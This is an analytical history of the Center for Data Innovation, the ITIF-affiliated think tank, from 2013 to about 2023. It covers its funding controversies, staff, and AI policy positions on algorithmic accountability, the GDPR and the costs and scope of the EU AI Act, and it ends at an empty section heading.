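# The Center for Data Innovation: its history and the people who have led its AI work, 2013–2026

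## Founding, purpose and funding under Daniel Castro, 2013–2015

The Center for Data Innovation is a think tank in Washington, D.C., that works on public policy for data and technologies that depend on it, including artificial intelligence (AI). The Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), a larger think tank in the same city, founded it in July 2013. Daniel Castro has directed the Center from the start and has also been president of ITIF since May 2026.

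Robert Atkinson founded ITIF in 2006 and ran it for the next twenty years. According to ITIF's *Robert D. Atkinson*, he came from the Progressive Policy Institute, a think tank close to centrist Democrats, where he was vice president and directed a project on technology and the "new economy". ITIF is a 501(c)(3) nonprofit, a US tax category for charitable and educational organizations, and it calls itself nonpartisan. It studies how technology makes economies grow and which government policies help or hinder that growth. In its statement of principles, ITIF holds that innovation is almost always a force for good, that economic policy exists to raise income per person, and that laws should treat large companies no worse than small ones. The Center applies much the same outlook to data.

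### The launch of July 2013

ITIF (2013) announced the Center on July 15, 2013, citing the unprecedented volume of data that computers were producing and the opportunities this created in healthcare, education and government services. Castro said that policymakers in states and cities, as well as in Washington, would need to be "data literate" to make sound decisions about collecting, analyzing and sharing information. The Center was to help people in government understand data and to explain government to the data industries.

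The Center first planned to send out a free weekly newsletter on big data, open data (data that governments and others publish for anyone to reuse), analytics and visualization. It also planned to organize Data Innovation Day, an event that ITIF had started earlier in 2013 with more than 60 participating organizations. The next one was scheduled for January 24, 2014.

For the other early project, Travis Korte, a research analyst at ITIF, planned to cross the country by train with the Millennial Trains Project, a crowdfunded tour for young people who each brought a project of their own. Korte had studied at Berkeley and had a background in journalism, computer science and statistics. Before joining ITIF, he launched the science section of The Huffington Post (ITIF, *Travis Korte*). ITIF was already inviting donations for the trip in June 2013, before the Center existed, because every traveler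 had to raise $5,000 from at least ten donors (*Promoting Data Innovation and Energy Innovation Across the U.S.A*, 2013). At that point the organizers wanted 100 travelers and ten cities. By August 6, ITIF (2013) was writing of 40 recruits and seven cities, and compared Korte's trip to Alexis de Tocqueville's travels through America in the 1830s. A National Geographic reporter who rode along counted 24 passengers (*On the Rails With Young Americans*, 2013).

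Korte visited the seven cities in ten days and wrote up the trip for the Center for Data Innovation. In the Bay Area he met staff of Yelp, the review site, which was working with city health departments to import their restaurant inspection results. In Chicago he talked to the city's director of analytics about how other cities might copy its methods, and in Omaha to an actuary who wanted more detailed data for property insurance. He drew two lessons for local government. The first was that data projects did well where a mayor or governor backed them by creating posts for data officials and endorsing events where volunteer programmers build tools from public records. The second was that such events were worth holding even when they produced few useful apps, because they introduced programmers to officials and nonprofits they would otherwise never have met.

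The launch announcement uses neither the term "AI" nor "machine learning". Korte's notes come close to the subject only in brief mentions of a professor's work on predictive models at Carnegie Mellon University in Pittsburgh and some early web search technology at Microsoft Research.

Korte's later publications come a little closer to AI. In 2014 and early 2015 he wrote about air safety, data in developing countries, New York City's use of analytics, and the EU's proposed General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), a privacy law that he thought would hinder medical research. In *A Day Without Algorithms*, from May 2014, he told opponents of technology to be careful what they wished for. In *Ensuring Fairness in the Age of the Algorithm*, from January 2015, he wrote that discrimination is hard to combat because it is hard to prove, and that data could help. The Center had made a related argument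 in August 2014, in comments on big data and privacy to the National Telecommunications and Information Administration, an agency of the US Commerce Department. It recommended that policymakers restrict specific harmful uses of data, promote reuse in general, and look to existing anti-discrimination law as a model for reducing misuse. Rules of that kind govern how people use data and leave its collection and the software largely unregulated, so they extend easily to AI.

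The Center for Data Innovation's first substantial work explicitly about AI was probably *The Promise of AI*, a collection of 70 real-world examples from 14 sectors. The Center's AI page features it beside *Digital Decision-Making*, Castro's testimony on machine learning and AI to the Senate commerce committee, but gives no date for either, so it is unclear which came first. None of the dozen publications that ITIF displays for Korte, the latest from March 17, 2015, has AI in its title, so the Center very likely took up the subject after his time there.

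That last publication does not establish the day Korte left. Staff dates in this report come from appointment notices, dated staff pages and the first and last articles under a person's name, though a byline alone does not prove employment. The biographies on the Center's website are unreliable for dates because old articles display later or outdated wording. For example, an event page from May 2021 already calls Castro president of ITIF.

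### Castro's two posts and the tie to ITIF

Castro has a bachelor's degree in foreign service from Georgetown University and a master's in information security technology and management from Carnegie Mellon. He spent part of his early career building virtual simulations to train people on security tools, as a visiting scientist at Pittsburgh's Software Engineering Institute. He then became an IT analyst at the Government Accountability Office, which audits the federal government for Congress. There he examined security and management controls at federal agencies and contributed to reports on the Securities and Exchange Commission and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation, according to *Daniel Castro*, a biography from Silicon Flatirons, a technology policy center at the University of Colorado.

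Castro's biographies at ITIF, Silicon Flatirons and the Wilson Center don't give the year he moved to ITIF. According to the ITIF biography, *Daniel Castro*, he was project director of two voting research programs with money from the US Election Assistance Commission. One of them, the Military Heroes Initiative, was about voting by injured service members. The commission funded ITIF's work on that subject in 2010, so Castro was probably at ITIF by then, about three years before the Center opened.

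The launch announcement gives Castro only the title of director. By November 2015 he was also vice president of ITIF, according to the announcement by ITIF (2015) that the Center was starting a European program in Brussels. The Wilson Center's *Daniel Castro* also lists both titles. FedScoop, a news site on government technology, put him on its 2013 list of influential people under 40, and in 2015 Commerce Secretary Penny Pritzker appointed him to the Commerce Data Advisory Council.

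ITIF and the Center describe their relationship slightly differently. In the 2015 release, ITIF called the Center an "affiliated research institute", which could mean a separate legal entity. The Center for Data Innovation's *About the Center* calls it "a part of" ITIF, which fits the facts better. ITIF lists the Center among its policy centers and, in that list, reserves the word "affiliate" for its Canadian center in Ottawa. Korte carried out one of the Center's first projects as an ITIF analyst. ITIF's *Center for Data Innovation* now lists three people, two with ITIF as their organization and one with the Center.

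There is also no sign of a separate board, budget or accounts. The Center names no board in its description of itself. The page where ITIF publishes its tax returns lists donors to ITIF as a whole, without separating out the Center's. ITIF's *Form 990* for 2011, which covers a period before the Center existed, reports all program spending, $2,124,895, as a single entry. If ITIF kept filing this way, its later returns would not show what the Center costs. The Center is most likely a program of ITIF with its own name and website.

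### Money, critics and ITIF's reply

The Center's money therefore comes through ITIF. The Center describes its supporters as corporations, charitable foundations and individuals, but doesn't name them. ITIF's *Our Supporters* lists everyone who gave ITIF more than $10,000 in the past fiscal year, without the amounts. Of its about sixty entries, five are foundations, one is anonymous, and nearly all the others are companies or trade associations. The companies include Google's parent Alphabet, Amazon, Apple, Meta, Microsoft, the chipmaker Nvidia and the AI developer Anthropic, along with drug makers, telephone companies and a railroad.

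Some individual payments are public. The Hewlett Foundation's *Information Technology and Innovation Foundation* records a grant of $100,000 over two years from November 2020, for ITIF's general work and its plan to hire a fellow in cybersecurity and technology policy. Google also sponsored an event that the Center itself and The Dialogue, an Indian policy group, scheduled in Washington for January 20, 2026, ahead of an AI summit in New Delhi.

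The best figures on ITIF's funding around the time of the Center's founding come from the technology site Gizmodo. After ITIF complained in February 2017 that journalists were too pessimistic about technology, Gizmodo responded by looking up ITIF's funders in tax forms for 2011 to 2014. It found $235,000 from CTIA, the wireless industry's association; $220,000 from the cable industry's association; about $199,000 from the Information Technology Industry Council, whose members include Amazon and Facebook; and $174,000 from the Motion Picture Association of America. Gizmodo could not determine how much companies gave directly, because a nonprofit of ITIF's type does not have to disclose its donors.

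A spokesperson told Gizmodo that no supporter provided more than a single-digit share of ITIF's budget and that contributors had no say in its analysis, much as a newspaper keeps its advertising department away from its editors. The first claim is plausible for the trade groups. CTIA's gifts averaged less than $60,000 a year, under 3 percent of ITIF's program spending in 2011. The wireless, cable and information technology associations together gave the equivalent of nearly 8 percent of that spending, so the industry's combined share could be much larger than any one donor's. A single-digit share could also be a large sum. ITIF's revenue in 2015 was about $3.4 million, so a donor providing 9 percent would have given about $300,000.

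Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl, two European groups that track corporate lobbying, complained in *The Lobby Network* (2021) that the Center had for a long time disclosed none of its funders. By their account, a list appeared only after they had publicly questioned the links between the Center, ITIF and the big technology companies, and most of the names on it were companies and their lobby groups. The Center's own website and policy papers still named no funders. The two groups also faulted Amazon, an ITIF supporter, for leaving the Center out of its entry in the EU's lobby register. They found the work of Bruegel, a Brussels economics institute that also had technology companies among its funders, relatively moderate, but counted the Center among the think tanks that seemed to represent the companies' interests outright. Their complaint about disclosure is easier to check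 than this judgment about the content of the Center's papers, and it still has merit, because the Center's description of itself gives the kinds of supporters it has but readers must go to ITIF's website for their names.

The sharpest exchange is more recent and involves SOMO, a Dutch organization that researches multinational companies. Silva and Norigami (2026), in *SOMO alleges that Big Tech is distorting democracy and dismantling safeguards*, presented SOMO's series on technology lobbying. One article in the series, *Innovation or irrelevance*, deals with EU law and places ITIF and the Center in a network of industry-funded groups that repeat the industry's message. The article cites the Center's defense of data-driven advertising before a vote in the European Parliament. The Center had argued, as the large platforms did, that such advertising helped small firms find customers and that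 critics unfairly accused it of undermining privacy.

ITIF called the suggestion that funding had cost it its independence "reductive, intellectually insulting nonsense". It told SOMO that it would have reached the same conclusions without the companies' money, and that it had at times criticized large technology companies or backed reforms they disliked. SOMO accepted that a think tank may sincerely believe its own analysis, but argued that companies fund organizations whose work will mostly suit them, and that the money then amplifies their views. ITIF's reply does not address that argument. A think tank that believes innovation is almost always good, and that a company's size is no reason for suspicion, is an obvious choice for a large technology company to fund.

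A case from before the Center's founding supports ITIF's claim to independence. ITIF backed the PROTECT IP Act and the Stop Online Piracy Act, two bills against online piracy, and acknowledged that many of its supporters disagreed. But the film industry's association, also an ITIF donor, wanted both bills passed.

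## The Brussels office and the first AI analysts, 2015–2019

The Center for Data Innovation opened a European program in Brussels on November 17, 2015, and named Paul MacDonnell head of European policy. Robert Atkinson said in ITIF's announcement that Europe, like the United States, had an outsized influence on data policy around the world, and that European policymakers needed an impartial source of research.

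### Three analysts in Brussels

MacDonnell came from Insurance Ireland, a trade association where he had been head of policy and EU affairs (New 2015, *Center for Data Innovation Launches European Policy Program*). He had started out in the government affairs division of the public relations firm Hill & Knowlton in London, and in 2001 he helped found Open Republic, an economic policy forum in Dublin (ITIF, *Paul MacDonnell*). His first work for the Center was comments to the European Commission on online platforms, data and cloud computing, dated December 17, 2015. The Brussels office held its inaugural event on February 29, 2016, when MacDonnell and Castro released a report titled *Europe Should Embrace the Data Revolution*. That winter MacDonnell also wrote for the Wall Street Journal, TechCrunch and EurActiv about big data, data regulation and open data, but none of his publications had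 AI in the title.

MacDonnell held the post only briefly and probably left in the middle of 2016. His last article as sole author is from March 4, 2016, and his last with Castro is from May 31. The next three in the Center's archive of European articles are all by Castro, followed by Nick Wallace's first on October 14. The Center may therefore have had no European analyst for up to four and a half months.

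Before joining the Center as a senior policy analyst, Wallace covered government technology at Ovum, a London consultancy, according to ITIF's *Nick Wallace*. Wallace turned the European work toward AI. In January 2017 Wallace attacked the GDPR's "right to explanation" of automated decisions, and later that year wrote about British rules for medical AI and sent evidence to the House of Lords committee on AI, as the Center for Data Innovation's archive shows. Wallace's last article, on France's plans for public-interest data and AI, is dated August 14, 2018.

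Castro and a colleague, Michael McLaughlin, wrote the European articles until November 4, 2018, when the Center announced Eline Chivot's appointment. This second gap lasted less than twelve weeks. *Center for Data Innovation Welcomes Eline Chivot to Lead Brussels Office* gave her title as senior policy analyst. She had researched defense, security and economic policy at a think tank in The Hague and then worked at DIGITALEUROPE, a technology trade association in Brussels. Within six weeks she was arguing against a French proposal for an international panel on AI modeled on the UN's climate panel.

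Chivot stayed for about two years. ITIF (2020) still described her as the Center's senior policy analyst in Brussels on August 27, 2020. The last publication on ITIF's *Eline Chivot* is from September 14 and the last event from December 9, so she probably left around the end of that year. She went on to advise the European People's Party, the main center-right party in EU politics, on digital policy, and the think tank GLOBSEC listed her in that post for a 2022 conference. She later became a policy analyst at the European Commission, according to the International Center for Law & Economics' *Eline Chivot*.

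### Joshua New and algorithmic accountability

Joshua New, a graduate of American University, did most of the AI work in Washington. He was writing for the Center by May 26, 2015, when it published his *EU Regulators Misunderstand Big Data*, ten weeks after Travis Korte's last ITIF publication. On July 22, 2016, New filed comments on AI with the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy. Three months later, the Center published *The Promise of AI*, a collection of examples by Castro and New.

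New also took part in the campaign for the OPEN Government Data Act, a bill to make federal agencies publish their data in formats that computers can read and anyone can reuse. The Center and the Data Coalition, an advocacy group, held a panel to introduce the bill on April 14, 2016. President Trump signed it on January 14, 2019, and on February 7 the Center held another panel on what should follow. ITIF's *Joshua New* lists New for both events, but the two panels are little evidence of how much the Center helped the bill through Congress.

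New's main work on AI, *How Policymakers Can Foster Algorithmic Accountability*, written with Castro, appeared on May 21, 2018. At the time, advocacy groups wanted companies to disclose or explain their algorithms, and some academics wanted a single agency to audit or license them. New and Castro opposed both ideas. They wanted existing regulators to deal with specific harms in their own fields and to hold an algorithm's "operator" responsible. By their definition, the operator is whoever puts the algorithm to use, such as a company that screens job applicants with AI, rather than a developer who only publishes the software.

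An operator would have to show that it could verify that the system worked as intended, and that it could find and correct harmful outcomes. To verify a system, it might inspect the code, ask for explanations, check that the same process runs in every case, or measure the algorithm's confidence. If a bank's software gives a payment only an 80 percent chance of being fraudulent, for example, the bank can send it to a person for review instead of blocking it. To find harm, an operator might assess the likely impact before and after deployment, analyze errors and test for bias.

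The regulator would examine these controls mostly after an operator had broken an existing law and caused significant harm, and would punish the operator more heavily if the controls were missing or careless. If the operator had acted in good faith, the regulator would weigh the harm against the algorithm's benefits before deciding on any penalty. New and Castro found a precedent for this balancing in the Federal Trade Commission's 1980 policy on unfair business practices.

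Their main objection to general transparency rules was that human decision-makers face no such rules. Taxi drivers often pass by passengers because of their race, and employers reject applicants with African-American-sounding names, yet they don't have to publish their reasons. A company could also escape a rule that covered only algorithms by handing the decision back to a person.

New and Castro doubted that disclosure would reveal much. After Reddit released part of its ranking algorithm, expert programmers disagreed publicly about what that part did. Researchers at Mount Sinai Hospital in New York used the records of 700,000 patients to build Deep Patient, a system that predicts disease, but could not say how it reached its predictions. Disclosure would also help competitors copy software and websites manipulate search rankings. Because the most accurate models are often the hardest to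 interpret, New and Castro thought that requiring companies to explain decisions would push them toward less accurate models.

New and Castro made exceptions for operators that lose little from their own mistakes. A bank loses money when its software misjudges a borrower, but a court system loses little when software wrongly keeps someone from getting parole. They therefore accepted open-source requirements for algorithms that influence judges, and impact assessments for public agencies that use algorithms in important decisions, such as those about welfare.

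The reliance on market incentives is the weakest part of the proposal. New and Castro themselves imagined a jobs website whose advertising algorithm uses zip codes and so favors one race, without the operator noticing or losing any money. Their framework would address such a case late, if at all. The Niskanen Center's *Whither Algorithmic Accountability*, a response from another Washington think tank, praised their flowchart for setting penalties but suggested that regulators and industry should also work out good practice before any harm occurs. The focus on operators is also a poor fit for AI now, because a business that rents a large language model can test its answers but has no control over how the developer trained it.

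New was a policy analyst when the report came out (ITIF 2018) and left as a senior policy analyst. In an undated profile for TheBridge, a network for people in technology and politics, New described much of the job as explaining away hype and fear about AI so that policymakers could tackle real issues. New published a proposal for a national AI strategy in December 2018. When President Trump launched the American AI Initiative by executive order two months later, New and Castro welcomed it but wrote that it did not go far enough. The last item under New's name in ITIF's *Publications*, on data and the opioid epidemic, is dated November 18, 2019. New then went to IBM. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Joshua New* gives the job title there as technology policy executive but does not include a starting date.

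### The GDPR and AI

New and Castro cited the GDPR as the model the United States should avoid. They relied on *The Impact of the EU’s New Data Protection Regulation on AI*, which the Center had published on March 27, 2018, two months before the law took effect. In that report, Wallace and Castro (2018) predicted that the GDPR would leave Europe second-tier in AI unless the EU amended it. They based most of their case on the law's rules for human review, explanation, erasure and reuse of data.

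Article 22 gives people the right not to be subject to a decision that a machine makes alone and that has legal or similarly significant effects, such as the refusal of a loan. A company may still automate such decisions when this is necessary for a contract or the customer consents, but the customer can then demand that a person step in. Wallace and Castro called this a tax on AI. The more complex a model is, the longer a qualified person needs to check its work, so they expected companies to use simpler models or none. The cost depends on how many customers ask for a review. Article 22 doesn't apply to uses such as film recommendations, which have no comparable effect.

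Articles 13 to 15 entitle people to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in these decisions. The wording does not specify whether a company must describe its system in general or explain each result. Wallace and Castro feared that a court would choose the stricter reading. Europe's top court had already derived the "right to be forgotten" from an older law that did not mention it.

The EU's privacy regulators had already addressed part of this. Their joint advisory body, the Article 29 Working Party, recommended that companies tell people what data an algorithm uses and how it generally reaches decisions, and wrote that this would "not necessarily" require a complex explanation or the full algorithm. This was close to what Wallace and Castro wanted the law to require. They conceded that the reading was reasonable, but objected that it was not binding and did not rule out a stricter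 one. The two sides therefore disagreed less about what companies should explain than about how certain the law was. The regulators were more demanding about human review. They wanted a reviewer who considers all the relevant data and has the authority and competence to change the decision, which supports Wallace and Castro's point that review would be expensive.

The argument about erasure is weaker. Article 17 lets people have their personal data erased in some cases, such as when they withdraw consent. Wallace and Castro claimed that some AI systems must "remember" their training data and could lose accuracy or even break without it. But a trained model usually runs on the numerical parameters it has learned, and keeps working after its owner deletes the original records. Wallace and Castro also cited an experiment in which removing one random data point made no significant difference.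 Their better point was that people who ask for erasure may resemble one another. If borrowers with an unusual but sound credit profile all withdrew their data, a lender's next model might treat similar customers unfairly.

The GDPR and machine learning conflict most plainly over the reuse of data, since developers often discover what data is good for only after collecting it. Under Article 6, a company that wants to use personal data for a new purpose generally needs fresh consent unless that purpose is compatible with the original one. Wallace and Castro cited the Royal Free Hospital in London, which the British privacy regulator faulted in 2017, under the law that preceded the GDPR, for testing an AI tool for kidney injuries on the records of 1.6 million patients. They proposed allowing reuse by default, except where it posed a significant risk or passed the data to another organization.

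Chivot took up the subject a year later, in a softer tone. In ITIF's release for the 2018 report, Wallace had called the GDPR "the wrong framework for AI". Chivot and Castro (2019), in *The EU Needs to Reform the GDPR to Remain Competitive*, called it a needed privacy framework with unintended consequences. They reduced ten recommendations to five and left out erasure. The five were more data processing in the public interest, reuse of data where the risk is minimal, no penalty for automating decisions, basic explanations, and fines in proportion to harm. They also reviewed EU countries' own efforts to open up data, such as Denmark's plan to release five public data sets, and judged these efforts useful but too scattered to make up for the GDPR's limits.

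With the GDPR now in force, Chivot and Castro could also cite figures on its effects. They put the initial cost of compliance for the world's 500 largest companies at $7.8 billion, and wrote that a drop in venture capital for European start-ups had eliminated up to 39,000 jobs. These figures are evidence that the GDPR was expensive for business in general, but they don't show how much AI development Europe lost.

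### The 2019 comparison of China, the EU and the United States

The Center tried to measure Europe's position in AI directly in *Who Is Winning the AI Race* (Castro, McLaughlin and Chivot, 2019), a report that ITIF (2019) announced on August 19, 2019. Castro, McLaughlin and Chivot compared China, the EU (which then included the United Kingdom) and the United States on 30 indicators in six categories. They assigned each indicator two to five points, depending on how important they judged it to be, and usually divided the points in proportion to each region's share of the total. For instance, China had 219 of the world's 500 fastest supercomputers, against 116 for the United States and 92 for the EU, so it received about half of the two points available. Where they lacked comparable numbers, they gave points by ranking the regions.

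| Category | Points available | United States | China | EU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Talent | 15 | 6.7 | 2.1 | 6.2 |
| Research | 15 | 7.6 | 3.6 | 3.8 |
| Company development | 25 | 14.9 | 4.8 | 5.3 |
| Adoption | 10 | 1.0 | 7.7 | 1.3 |
| Data | 25 | 8.1 | 11.6 | 5.4 |
| Hardware | 10 | 6.0 | 2.5 | 1.5 |
| Total | 100 | 44.2 | 32.3 | 23.5 |

China's second place depended on adoption and data, where it earned 19.3 of its 32.3 points. Several indicators in those categories, such as broadband subscriptions and the number of people paying by phone, favor a country with a large population. The EU was ahead of China in the other four categories combined. When Castro and colleagues adjusted for the size of the workforce, the United States rose to 58.2 points, the EU moved into second place with 24.3, and China fell to third with 17.5.

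Regulation had little effect on the EU's score. Castro and colleagues ranked the EU last for regulatory barriers to data, but ranking first would have added only 1.7 points to its score and left it well behind China. Private investment mattered more. In 2017 alone, AI start-ups in the United States raised more than those in the EU did from 2016 through 2018, as did start-ups in China. The EU was thus far behind before the GDPR took effect, although an earlier EU privacy law also restricted the reuse of data.

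Castro (2021) updated *Who Is Winning the AI Race* and found that the United States still had a substantial lead, that China had narrowed the gap in some important areas and that the EU had fallen further behind. He again urged the EU to make its rules friendlier to innovation. Wallace and Castro had predicted a decline after 2018, but a shortage of investment could also have caused it, and this kind of ranking cannot separate the effect of the EU's rules from that of investment.

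## Hodan Omaar, Benjamin Mueller and Patrick Grady during the AI Act debate, 2020–2023

Three new analysts worked on AI at the Center between 2020 and 2023. Hodan Omaar covered US policy. Benjamin Mueller and then Patrick Grady wrote mainly about the AI Act, the EU's general law on artificial intelligence, which the European Commission proposed in April 2021.

### Arrivals and departures

Omaar probably joined ITIF and the Center in March 2020. *Hodan Omaar*, a profile on the organization-chart website The Org, lists that month as both the start of this job and the end of one as a technology risk consultant at Deloitte UK. Omaar has a master's degree in economics and mathematics from the University of Edinburgh and also worked in Berlin on a financial model for storing data on a blockchain. OECD's *Hodan Omaar*, a speaker biography for a 2021 conference, lists Omaar as a policy analyst working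 on US AI policy in fields such as healthcare, education and government, which suggests that the post was in Washington.

Mueller had been chief of staff at a financial technology company in London and had a doctorate in international relations from the London School of Economics. The page for the Center's May 2021 event *EU Preparing for the Global AI Race* lists him as a senior policy analyst, but it also lists Castro as president of ITIF, a title he did not yet hold. The first firm date for Mueller's work there is July 26, 2021, when ITIF published his report on the cost of the AI Act. Eline Chivot had left around the end of 2020, so the Center may again have spent several months without a European analyst.

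Mueller's last known article for the Center is *The EU's Proposed Online Political Advertising Law is a Good Start*, from June 2022. GLOBSEC listed him as the Center's senior policy analyst for its 2022 forum. He probably left in the second half of 2022, since Grady was taking part in the Center's European events by November 22. It is unclear where Mueller went next.

Grady came to the Center from the Internet Commission, where he was project lead, and had worked on strategy at the European Institute of Innovation and Technology, an EU body. The Center for Data Innovation's page *Patrick Grady* lists him as a policy analyst for AI and content moderation. His first period there was short, and ITIF's page *Patrick Grady* lists nothing between a paper of May 1, 2023, and his return in 2026. According to the ITIF page, he ran the technology practice of a Brussels public affairs consultancy before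 coming back.

The Center had hired Chivot to lead its Brussels office, but after Chivot the office probably had analysts and no formal head. The Center announced Mueller's and Grady's reports from Brussels, calling Mueller a "senior policy analyst" and Grady a "policy analyst". In December 2021 it still said it had staff in Brussels.

### Mueller's estimate of €31 billion

The Commission's proposal banned a few uses of AI, such as social scoring by public authorities. It imposed most of its duties on "high-risk" uses, such as software that helps decide who gets a job, a loan or a place at a school. ITIF's *How Much Will Artificial Intelligence Act Cost Europe* (2021) lists these duties, including error-free training data, constant human oversight, technical documentation, an assessment of whether the system complies with the law, and a quality management system (a company's procedures for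 designing, testing and monitoring its products).

In *AI Act Would Cost the EU Economy €31 Billion Over 5 Years*, Mueller expected the annual cost to reach €10.9 billion by 2025 and AI investment to fall by almost 20 percent. The €31 billion total left out effects that are harder to price, such as lower productivity growth and founders moving abroad.

Mueller took his main figures from the European Commission's *Study to Support an Impact Assessment of Regulatory Requirements for Artificial Intelligence* (2021), which the Centre for European Policy Studies (CEPS), a Brussels think tank, carried out with two consultancies, ICF and Wavestone. According to a summary by DataGuidance, the study put the cost of compliance for an average AI product at about €30,000 a year, or roughly 17 percent of the total investment. Mueller treated the 17 percent as an extra cost on all AI spending in Europe.

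His example of a small firm was a business with a turnover of €10 million and one high-risk product. The study estimated that setting up a quality management system and having one product assessed would cost between €193,000 and €330,050, plus €71,400 a year for maintenance. The highest set-up cost and one year's maintenance add up to €401,450, which Mueller rounded to "up to €400,000". He calculated that this would take about 40 percent of the firm's profits, which implies profits of about €1 million. The example therefore describes a firm that has no quality management system, pays the maximum and bears the whole cost in one year.

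### The rebuttals

The press quickly reported the estimate, converted to $36 billion in one headline. A Commission official told Tech Monitor, a technology news site, that the findings appeared "flawed" because Mueller had applied the percentage to all AI investment rather than only to high-risk systems.

Meeri Haataja, the head of a Finnish AI company, and Joanna Bryson, a professor at the Hertie School in Berlin, responded in August 2021 with *What costs should we expect from the EU's AI Act?* They called the Center a "high-profile US lobbyist" and pointed out that Mueller had mistakenly attributed his figures to the Commission's own impact assessment, when they came from the supporting study. The difference matters because the Commission used the study selectively and left some categories of cost out of its assessment.

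CEPS, which knew the study best, published the most detailed rebuttal. According to its *Clarifying the costs for the EU's AI Act* (2021), the study had assumed that only 10 percent of AI systems would have to bear the compliance cost, and the Commission expected between 5 and 15 percent. CEPS thought that Mueller had probably multiplied 17 percent by the highest estimate of all AI investment. That explanation is consistent with a Commission forecast, cited by Haataja and Bryson in *Reflections on the EU's AI Act* (2022), of roughly €65 billion in AI investment a year by 2025. Seventeen percent of that is about €11 billion, almost exactly Mueller's annual figure.

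Mueller told Tech Monitor that the 10 percent was arbitrary and that the sectors with high-risk uses made up as much as 35 percent of the European economy. CEPS answered that the law covered particular applications and not whole sectors. In education, for example, it covered software that grades students or decides who is admitted, but not every program a school uses. Even Mueller's own 35 percent cannot justify his total, which shrinks in proportion to the share of AI investment that is high-risk:

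| High-risk share of AI investment | Origin of the share | Cost over five years |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | Mueller's calculation | €31 billion |
| 35% | Mueller's figure for the sectors affected | about €11 billion |
| 15% | Commission's upper figure | about €4.7 billion |
| 10% | CEPS study | about €3.1 billion |
| 5% | Commission's lower figure | about €1.6 billion |

These amounts are still too high if companies already do some of what the law requires, such as testing their software for accuracy. CEPS said it was common practice to subtract such work. Mueller replied that the law was unnecessary if companies were already doing this work. The Commission answered that it could not leave safety and fundamental rights to the goodwill of companies. Mueller's two claims can't both be fully true, since a law that changes nothing in practice would not cost €31 billion.

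Mueller had a stronger case about small companies. A new software company may well have no quality management system, and CEPS itself called the costs "relevant", especially for smaller businesses. Commission staff said that most makers of AI already had such systems, so that including the cost would be "misleading" (ITIF's *The Fight to Define When AI Is 'High Risk'* (2021)). The Commission also told Tech Monitor that the €400,000 came from one expert's estimate for medical device companies with 100 employees.

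The Center published a fuller answer, *More Than Meets The AI*, on December 1, 2021 (Barczentewicz and Mueller, 2021). Mikołaj Barczentewicz, a law lecturer at the University of Surrey, and Mueller argued that the Commission had counted only the costs to existing companies and ignored those that would never start. They quoted the CEPS study's warnings that the real share of high-risk systems was unknown and that the one-off expense could deter newcomers. They also argued that the Act defined AI so broadly that its high-risk rules would apply to much ordinary software. These are good reasons to doubt the 10 percent figure, but they don't justify applying the cost to all AI. The paper repeated the estimate of more than €30 billion without recalculating it.

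The small-firm figure continued to be cited, though not always with its qualifications. Axel Voss, a German member of the European Parliament, wrote that setting up a quality management system would cost "at least" €400,000 (Voss, 2022), the amount Mueller's report had given as the maximum. Voss also argued that the official estimates were too low because they assumed a wage of €32 an hour, well below what AI developers and compliance specialists earn.

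### Costs since the Act was adopted

The Act entered into force in August 2024, but most estimates of its cost published since then are still forecasts. *Making digital regulation work*, an article on the OECD's AI policy website, put the cost of following the Act's technical standards at about €200,000 a year or more for smaller businesses. The Parliament Magazine's *€31bn cost on Europe's Innovators*, which argues industry's case, estimated that a company with 50 workers and a high-risk tool would pay €320,000 to €600,000 at the start, then up to €150,000 a year. Both estimates are in the range of Mueller's small-firm example or above it, but neither measures what companies have paid.

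BSI (2025), a certification company, charges €2,390 a day to assess a quality management system under the Act. The number of days depends on factors such as the size of the company being assessed, how many AI systems it has and how well developed its procedures are. Ten days would cost €23,900, far less than the totals in the forecasts. If the forecasts are right, most of the expense must come from the company's own preparation.

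The standards have been slow to appear. European standards bodies planned about 35, and a company may need six to twelve months to implement one. Bertelsmann Stiftung's *Simplifying European AI Regulation*, based on 15 interviews and a workshop, found significant hurdles even before the first provisions had taken full effect. The Council of the EU has circulated plans to simplify the law, including wider use of regulatory sandboxes, in which companies test systems under a regulator's supervision. Mueller's concern about the burden on small firms therefore had some merit, but nothing since the law's adoption supports his total.

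### Grady's narrower definition of AI

Grady came to focus mainly on how broadly the Act defined AI. The Commission's draft covered logic-based systems and statistical methods as well as machine learning. Barczentewicz and Mueller gave the example of a school that uses a simple spreadsheet macro to check whether applicants live in its catchment area. Because the macro helps decide who gets a place, it would count as high-risk AI, and the school would have to meet all the requirements.

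In 2021 Barczentewicz and Mueller had suggested that lawmakers either restrict the law to "black-box" machine learning, whose results people cannot trace or understand, or define AI by what a system can do. Grady chose the first option. ITIF's *The AI Act Should Be Technology Neutral* (2023), the introduction to his report of February 1, 2023, argues that the law should cover only technologies with risks that other software does not have. His proposed text, in ITIF's *AI Act Should Be Tech Neutral to Avoid Slowing Innovation* (2023), defined AI as a system that uses machine learning to infer how to reach its objectives, "based on parameters unknown to the provider or user". If the EU could not fix the scope, Grady wanted it to reconsider the law altogether, because he thought poor legislation was worse than none.

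Grady also wrote that conformity assessments alone could cost up to €400,000. This exaggerated Mueller's figure further, because that figure also included a quality management system and a year's maintenance.

Grady argued that a law limited to one kind of software can still be technology-neutral, because neutrality allows special rules for special risks. But opaque machine learning is not the only software that harms people. In *What's in a Name?*, a CEPS paper from the same month, Renda and Engler (2023) pointed to racial and gender bias in computer programs as far back as the 1970s. An applicant who receives no explanation can no more inspect a simple formula than a neural network. In the school example, a child could lose a place because of a mistake in the list of postcodes, however basic the macro.

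Andrea Renda and Alex Engler also warned that a narrow definition would be easy to evade. A developer could train a model with machine learning and then translate the result into step-by-step code that falls outside the law. Other developers might give up a more accurate method to avoid regulation. Barczentewicz and Mueller had already conceded that their black-box option would penalize systems that are accurate and reliable but impossible to explain.

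Grady's wording also ties interpretability to whether someone knows a system's parameters, which is a poor test. The developer of a neural network can look up every one of its parameters, which are stored numbers, without understanding how they lead to an answer. The user of a simple credit formula may not know its parameters at all.

Renda and Engler wanted a broad definition, with a new EU AI Office working with regulators in each field to specify which techniques and uses were high-risk. They noted that most systems that counted as AI would still face no requirements, because the high-risk category was small. This weakens Grady's complaint about spreadsheets in general, but the school would still face requirements because its macro is high-risk. By then the Council, where national governments negotiate EU laws, had proposed a narrower definition centered on systems that "infer" how to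 do a task, so Grady was not alone in thinking the original too broad.

### The "tech panics" paper

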